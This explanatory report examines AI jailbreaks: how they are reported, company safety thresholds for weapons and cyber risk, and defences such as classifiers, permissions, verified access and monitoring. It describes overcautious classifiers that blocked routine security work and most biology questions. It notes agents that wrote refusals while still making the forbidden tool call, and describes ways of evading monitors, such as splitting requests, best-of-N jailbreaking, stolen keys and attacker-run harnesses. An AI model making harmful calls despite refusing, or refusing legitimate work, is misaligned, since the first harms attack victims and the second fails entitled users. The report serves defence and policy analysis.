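Reporting a jailbreak is harder at the other large companies. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method, and they got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only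 an automated reply.

Poor staffing could explain this, but companies also have a legal reason to avoid such reports. A written record that a developer knew about a danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. When companies do respond, they grade the jailbreak themselves, often by criteria the researcher can't see. Even Gleave's organisation, which tests models for many leading developers, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

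Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore welcome the CJS scale and want similar public criteria for other catastrophic risks. A biological version could not copy the four axes unchanged. The CJS scale reflects the size of the harm mainly in the top score for capability gain, but for a weapon that could start a pandemic, the size of the harm might outweigh everything else. CNAS's "unlocks" would be a better starting point, because it requires raters to consider how much harm the content could do.

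They also propose that researchers be able to appeal a company's grade to an independent expert, and that companies publish how often their leaders overrule the result. In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at the same time. The researcher could publish after a limited period for fixing the problem. CNAS would give much of this work to the government, which could act quickly on a serious report. But the government was a party to the dispute in June, and an independent body might find it easier to tell officials that a jailbreak was minor.

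Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. Developers can still choose whether to take part.

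## How do safety frameworks and threat assessments separate the two risks?

A severity rating such as Anthropic's CJS score describes a jailbreak that someone has already found. AI companies also decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection. They publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the most severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

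### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A company first defines a capability threshold, which is a dangerous ability such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then tests whether a new model has that ability. If the model does, the company must add certain safeguards before release or, at the highest thresholds, during development.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes three points at which developers often run these tests. They test the model before adding safeguards to find the most it can do, and again afterwards to see how much the safeguards help. They also test as close to release as possible, because late training can change what a model can do. A newly discovered jailbreak doesn't change the result of the test without safeguards, because the model already had the dangerous ability.

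The jailbreak matters when the company judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose that a model without safeguards would contribute to ten serious incidents a year, and that its safeguards prevent 99% of them. The expected number is then 0.1 a year. If a public jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely for six months, the number rises to about five, although the model's capability rating stays the same. (These figures are invented, and no company publishes such a calculation.)

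Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends that developers of models with dangerous weapons abilities show that their protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A universal jailbreak could defeat that case, but a one-off jailbreak would do little to undermine it. In a note on an earlier revision, from May 2025, Anthropic said its main weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than model theft to lead to this.

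### OpenAI's two kinds of threshold

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks with different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, is the company's own policy and covers harms involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

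The two frameworks have nearly the same thresholds, and both distinguish what a model could help someone do from what it could do on its own. "High" in the older framework corresponds to Tier 2 in the newer one, and "Critical" to Tier 3.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High, or Tier 2 | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
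| Critical, or Tier 3 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment "without human intervention" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. The High threshold for weapons describes the danger of a text jailbreak, since the novice still has to make the weapon. The High threshold for cyber attacks mostly concerns automation. A chatbot that explained hacking clearly to thousands of beginners might not cross it, though OpenAI's wording could also cover other ways of removing bottlenecks.

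The newer framework makes this difference clearer by describing a lower tier. OpenAI puts "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" in Tier 1, the lowest, if the attackers use known methods. Advice to a working hacker can fall in that tier, while advice that lets a novice make a known biological weapon belongs in the middle tier. This ranking makes sense if hackers can already find most of the advice elsewhere and the worst outcome of a biological attack is far more severe than that of a cyberattack.

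The Critical threshold for weapons separates the two risks more clearly than anything else in either document. A model can cross it by giving an expert enough help, which could happen entirely in a chat window, or by operating equipment itself, which requires tools.

### The first model rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The assessment covered what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", rather than in a chat window alone.

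The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a partial pause. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the slowdown didn't clearly break the rule. The company was also responding to a separate incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face.

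Many of the new precautions depended on whether a model had tools. OpenAI had previously monitored its riskiest internal uses of models, but not every use that involved tools. It extended monitoring to all tool-based evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI required stronger isolation for running model-written code and added controls to keep riskier work away from the internet.

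These rules apply to OpenAI's own research, where the dangers include a model doing something harmful that nobody asked for. They don't test how Astra responds when a customer tries to jailbreak it. But they do reflect the fact that the same model needs different safeguards when it can act, which the capability rating alone doesn't show. OpenAI plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to take more account of the environments in which models operate.

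### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has two misuse thresholds, both based on the help a model could give people with weapons. The first covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The second covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. With such a model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

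Neither threshold specifies whether the model only advises the team or also operates tools. An expert could get the missing knowledge from a long conversation, or an agent could run the design software itself. Anthropic would count both if the team ended up with the same ability. The thresholds therefore only imply a separation between text and action, through the amount of work the model could take over.

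Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. It has one for models that might commit sabotage, but that threshold concerns a model pursuing a harmful goal, not an attacker jailbreaking a model. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed a cyber category for Anthropic, taken from an earlier version of the policy. The category covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", so it included both helping an attacker and automating an attack.

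Anthropic instead covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. That framework also sorts capabilities into tiers. But someone who read only the better-known policy would miss cyber offence, the subject of Anthropic's most public dispute over a jailbreak.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are also less binding than they may seem. The policy, rewritten in February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because pausing while others continued might leave the least careful companies in the lead. It does promise to keep its weapons protections, including classifiers and rewards for reporting jailbreaks, at least as strong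 as the existing ones.

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the scale of added harm, whereas OpenAI uses detailed descriptions. As of January 2026, a model reached DeepMind's threshold if it provided "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. It could do so either by helping a thousand amateurs or by running a few attacks itself.

The company used to separate these risks. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one cyber threshold for automating attacks on poorly protected organisations and another for enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks. A single threshold covers models that are moderately dangerous in both ways, which could fall below both separate thresholds. But crossing it gives little indication of which safeguards a model needs, because those that work for a persuasive adviser may not stop an agent.

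### What the largest companies agree on

In a February 2026 report based on discussions among experts at its member companies, the Frontier Model Forum found that the companies' cyber thresholds usually include one or both of two dangers. One is "non-expert uplift", where a model lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is "autonomous cyberattack", where a model carries out an entire attack on its own.

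This is similar to the distinction between text and tool-use jailbreaks, but not identical. A novice can get uplift from a chatbot's instructions or from an agent that does the work. The 2025 extortionist used a coding agent but directed much of the operation, so that case involved tool use without full autonomy. A framework that covered only attacks a model could carry out without human involvement would miss most of the known attacks with jailbroken agents, in which people at least chose the targets.

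The individual companies' thresholds also mix the two dangers in different ways:

| Company | Cyber threshold, as of January 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Help and automation together |
| Meta | Automatically breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish | Automation |
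| Meta | Causes widespread economic damage through long-running scams at scale | The outcome, by either route |
| Microsoft, medium level | Partly automates tasks such as choosing targets for a low-skilled attacker, but doesn't carry out the attack | Help |
| Microsoft, high level | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Help |

Meta defines its scam threshold by the harm and does not specify the method, so the threshold covers both a chatbot that writes the messages and an agent that also sends them. This is useful when criminals can switch between the two.

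Several important terms still have no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies must judge for themselves when help is "significant" and have not agreed on what counts as the best available security. Most thresholds focus on unskilled attackers and give less attention to experts and state-backed groups, who may be able to do the most damage.

The Forum also leaves open whether to measure the combined effect of small gains by many novices or one attacker's ability to do something much larger. A threshold based on one attacker could miss the harm from instructions that thousands of people use.

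### When a chat test stands in for both

Companies need separate tests for how much a model helps people and how much it can do alone, because a result on one doesn't establish the other. To measure help, researchers can run a controlled trial like the biology study of 153 novices, comparing people who have a model with people who don't. To measure automation, they can put an agent in a cyber range, a simulated network where it has to work out how to move from one machine to the next without human help.

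The Forum's list of warning signs partly blurs this distinction. The Forum recommends checking whether a model can do five tasks much better than existing resources allow. It lists planning an attack as something a model might assist with, and attacking a well-defended target as something a model might do alone. For the other three tasks (finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware and gaining further access inside a system), it accepts either assistance or autonomous work as evidence. A company could therefore report one of these three signs in its model without making clear whether a person had to do the rest.

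Agent tests have their own weaknesses. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. The tester tells the model exactly what to look for, and the model may have seen the solution in its training data. Cyber ranges are more realistic but often have no defenders. These problems can make a model look more capable than it would be in a real attack. But tests can also miss abilities that better tools or instructions might bring out, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do.

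The larger gap is in tests of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent tests for measuring capability, but defines a safeguard evaluation as a test of how a model responds to potentially harmful requests. It groups safeguard evaluations with tests of a model's cyber knowledge. A company that followed these definitions literally could find that its model was dangerous when given tools, then conclude that its safeguards worked after testing them only in chat.

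In experiments that compared models with and without tools, most models refused less often once they had tools, and some wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. A chat test can be good evidence of whether a model will give dangerous instructions, because the attacker wants the text itself. For an agent, testers also have to check what the model did and whether the safeguards held throughout the task.

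OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a jailbroken model faced hundreds of tool calls, measured capability and safeguards on the same tasks. The Forum describes red-team exercises, in which security experts probe a model in less predictable ways. But its report explicitly leaves jailbreak prevention out of scope, so its members agree on when a model is dangerous but not on how long the model's safeguards must withstand a jailbreak.

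### Starting from the attack or the setting

In security work, a threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. The Forum recommends that AI companies divide an attack into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages that most limit attackers. Google DeepMind researchers used a similar method in 2025 to judge where AI would most reduce the cost of an attack.

In an invented example of this method, an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours: ten to research the target, 60 to find and exploit a flaw, and 30 to move through the network and take data. A model that halves the research time saves five hours, while one that halves the time spent on the flaw saves 30. If the attacker can't find a usable flaw without the model, the hours saved understate the model's importance, because it makes the attack possible.

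Analysing an attack by stage can show where tools matter most, such as in moving through the network, but not whether a person or an AI agent carried out each stage. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, has the same entry for moving between machines whether a person follows a chatbot's advice or an agent acts alone. Anthropic encountered this limit when it applied the catalogue to 832 banned accounts. It concluded that the usual ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well now that AI can chain many parts of an attack together.

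Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has a method that makes the setting explicit. It analyses a risk by the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. Three invented cases show what this adds:

| | Weapons advice | Network attack | Leaked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | A chat window with no tools | The attacker's own harness, with intrusion tools | A company's assistant, connected to customer files |
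| Threat source | A novice who wants to cause mass harm | A criminal who wants money | An outsider with no special skill |
| Enabling capability | Expert knowledge of biology | Finding and exploiting flaws over a long task | Looking up a record |

The first two cases fit the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The third does not, because the danger comes from the assistant's access to the files, not from an unusual ability. A developer could correctly find that its model was below every threshold and still have customers for whom a jailbreak would be serious.

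Developers can't know everything customers will connect to a model, so capability thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which models need strong protection everywhere, as long as nobody takes a low rating to mean that every deployment is safe.

### Government and international assessments

Public assessments of AI risk mostly describe what attackers can do, and seldom treat jailbreaks as a separate subject. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses AI help with biological and chemical weapons separately from cyber attacks. On weapons, it focuses mainly on whether models give novices knowledge they would otherwise lack. On cyber attacks, it describes AI carrying out more of the stages while people still direct the overall operation.

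The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, made a similar distinction in May 2025. It expected AI to make existing attack methods faster and more effective up to 2027, but thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before then and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

Part of that forecast has held up, since people still directed the best-documented attacks with jailbroken agents. But OpenAI's rating of Astra shows that the technical reason for involving people has weakened. Attackers may keep making the main decisions because they want control, even when the model can work without their help.

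### Manipulation and permissions

Security professionals who build software around AI models separate the two risks most clearly, because they have to decide which part of a system to fix. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and classes jailbreaking as a form of it. A separate entry, "excessive agency", covers applications that give a model tools it doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, or freedom to take important actions without a person's approval.

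The company assistant that leaks customer records is open to manipulation and also has excessive agency. If it could open only the file of the customer it was talking to, the same manipulation would expose no other customer's records. Excessive agency can also cause harm with no attacker, for example when an assistant misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder.

MITRE makes a related distinction in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists jailbreaking a model and using an agent's connected tools as separate techniques. Unlike OWASP's list, ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it records the misuse of a tool more directly than the decision to give the model too much access.

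## Which defences work against each kind of jailbreak?

A text jailbreak has succeeded once the user has the answer, so a defence has to work before then. Defences against a tool-use jailbreak can also work after the model agrees to make a call, because a harness still has to execute it. Permissions and isolation can stop the action at that point, however thoroughly the model has been jailbroken, but only if whoever runs the harness wants to stop the attack.

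### Stopping an answer before it arrives

Developers rely on refusal training and safety classifiers to keep dangerous text from reaching the user. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a dedicated classifier can check an answer as the model writes it and intervene immediately. Deciding what to block is harder, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

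Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
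| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Activities in the first category help attackers far more than defenders. The boundary is not clear-cut, since security teams regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, but Anthropic blocks both because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. It plans to block the second category only until it can better limit access to people it trusts. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, although it was among the harms for which refusals weakened most once models had tools.

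Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they also block. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. As a made-up example, suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers stop 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. With a wide margin, they stop 99 but wrongly block 5%, or about 50,000. Stopping nine more harmful requests therefore means blocking about 40,000 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to a serious attack, but not if a weaker model would have answered all nine.

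Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It said at launch that the safeguards passed fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model, but that average is a poor guide for people who do security work all day. The trade publication CSO reported that Fable 5 rerouted routine work by Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, including incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so rerouting this work was presumably a mistake.

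After the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Legitimate users lost even more in biology, where the text itself can be the main danger. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the less capable Opus 5 by about 85%. This helped legitimate users, who could then ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but published no detection rate, so outsiders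 can't tell whether it now misses more of them.

### Do these safeguards also stop tool calls?

A tool call leaves the model as text, so a provider's classifier can block it before any harness executes it, even a harness that belongs to the attacker. Such blocking stopped most of the long cyber tasks in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers have also measured several cheaper remedies, mostly on small models or in mild tests:

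| Remedy | Study | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written refusals | Nawal and colleagues | Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three of seven models, with no clear result in the others |
| A safety warning, a tool description that discourages unsafe calls, or both | Nawal and colleagues | Harmful calls fell by 14.2 points on average, but with both, models still made calls for 6% to 72% of harmful requests |
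| Repeating the original request and image before the final answer | Takehi and colleagues | Failed refusals fell by 7.6% on average |
| Judging the request from plain-text tool descriptions first | Pan and colleagues | Average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 70.6% |

Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included a tool call. The refusals carried over to tool calls in three models, which still used the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. The same training made Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stop using the tool for harmless requests, while Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls. The team trained each model only once, and the tool could only fetch web pages. A developer therefore can't count on refusal training carrying over to tool calls without testing the calls themselves.

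Repeating the request has a modest effect. If the 7.6% reduction is relative, repeating the request lowers the average failure rate of 38% by about 3 points, roughly half of the 5.7 points that tools had added. A company can add this step to its own agent without retraining the model, but an attacker who writes the harness can leave it out, along with any safety warning or rewritten tool description.

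### Stopping an action after the model has agreed

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to limit what a model can do in its operating environment. A company can isolate the model from sensitive systems (sandboxing) and restrict its access to files and the network. It can also require a person's approval before the model runs code, and limit how many requests the model can make and how long it works alone.

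Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can issue refunds, and a customer jailbreaks it. The shop could let the assistant open only that customer's orders and cap its refunds at $100 each and 20 a day. The most the shop could lose through refunds is then

*greatest loss = limit per action × actions per day × days until someone notices*

If nobody notices for three days, the loss is at most $6,000. A more persuasive jailbreak would not raise that figure, because ordinary software enforces the limits and the model cannot override them. Information has no equivalent limit, since a single answer may contain everything the attacker wanted.

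Human approval can catch actions that fixed limits miss, such as a refund for an item the shop never sold. But it takes time, and an employee who must approve hundreds of routine actions a day may stop reading them. It is therefore most useful for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database.

The case for these controls is based on their design, and the Forum gives no figures for how much harm permissions, sandboxes or approval prevent. The reasoning is strong, but it assumes that the limits are in place, which they were not in Anthropic's 2026 testing accidents. Permissions also don't distinguish between good and bad uses of an allowed action, so an assistant allowed to email any customer can send all of them a fraudulent message. These controls don't stop text jailbreaks either, because an agent in a sealed environment can still show its user an exploit to copy and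 use elsewhere.

### When the attacker controls the tools

An organisation can restrict its own agent, but not one that someone else runs against it. The 2025 espionage group ran Claude Code on its own machine and set the agent's permissions. The attackers also gave the human approval for the most important steps, so this approval did not protect the targets.

| Who runs the agent | Who can limit its tools | Who can block or monitor the model |
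|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider | The provider |
| An organisation, using a commercial model | The organisation | The organisation and the provider |
| An attacker, using a commercial model | Only the attacker | The provider |
| An attacker, using a downloaded open-weight model | Only the attacker | Only the attacker |

In the third case, the provider can't remove the attacker's tools, but it can stop the model from directing them. It can block individual requests, restrict access to the models with the fewest safeguards, or find and close the attacker's account.

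### Verified access for professionals

Blocking high-risk security work also blocks the people whose job is to test defences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved users Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards. In October 2026 the company replaced its single level of access with three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
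| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |

An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls outgoing network connections. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

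Verification gives the provider evidence of who is asking and with what authority, which the request can't supply. It also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. Anthropic requires applicants to replace the keys that connect their programs to Claude at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It has published no estimate of how much misuse the programme prevents, so the case for verification also rests mainly on its design.

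The burden on legitimate work is easier to see. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Independent researchers can't apply for either of the upper tiers, and the safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to use for finding bugs and studying malware. Anthropic and OpenAI now have considerable power over which defenders get the strongest tools.

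### Linking requests that look harmless one by one

An attacker can also divide the work so that no single request looks dangerous. For example, they might ask for a list of the machines on a network in one session, about an error in a login script in another, and for help compressing some database files in a third. An administrator might make any of these requests on an ordinary day, but together, and from an account that has never done such work before, they could be signs of a break-in.

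Stolen accounts create the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will get through. A monitor that discards each request after checking it would miss the pattern.

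Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store their data would break privacy rules. They objected mainly to Anthropic's staff reading confidential material that their own employees were already trained and cleared to read.

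Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Customers keep their requests and Claude's answers in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

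When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no conversation text. The customer's security team then reviews the relevant transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses an operation against roughly 50 organisations to illustrate the need for monitoring across sessions. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so a check of any one session might have found only a fragment of the attack.

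The arrangement should work best when the customer is also a victim, such as when someone has stolen its key or its own agent has exceeded its instructions. It offers less protection if the security team ignores the alerts or an attacker works on that team. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot yet judge how often the system would catch a real attack.

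Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the model provider closes the account after that, the agent can no longer use the model, but the attackers keep any data they have copied.

Banning the user can still help against a text jailbreak if they need more answers, but they may be able to continue with another account or another company's model.

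### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, an account or any logs that the developer can see. They can also train away its refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples, according to research the Forum cites. A company that hosts the model for others can still add classifiers and monitor how people use it, so an attacker has to run a private copy to avoid both.

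The developer's best opportunity to act is before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. The Forum warns that this also removes knowledge that scientists and defenders need, and that a model may work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. A user can also supply it in a request. Tools probably weaken this defence further, because an agent with web access can look up what the developer removed.

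Once an attacker has a private copy of the model, the remaining defences are those that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders and ordinary network security. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of network attacks, basic defences kept every model it had tested from completing the attack, though stronger models may overcome those defences.

Many real networks lack basic protection. Installing overdue updates and changing a default password would have closed several of the routes that the jailbroken agent reported using in the European telecom attack.
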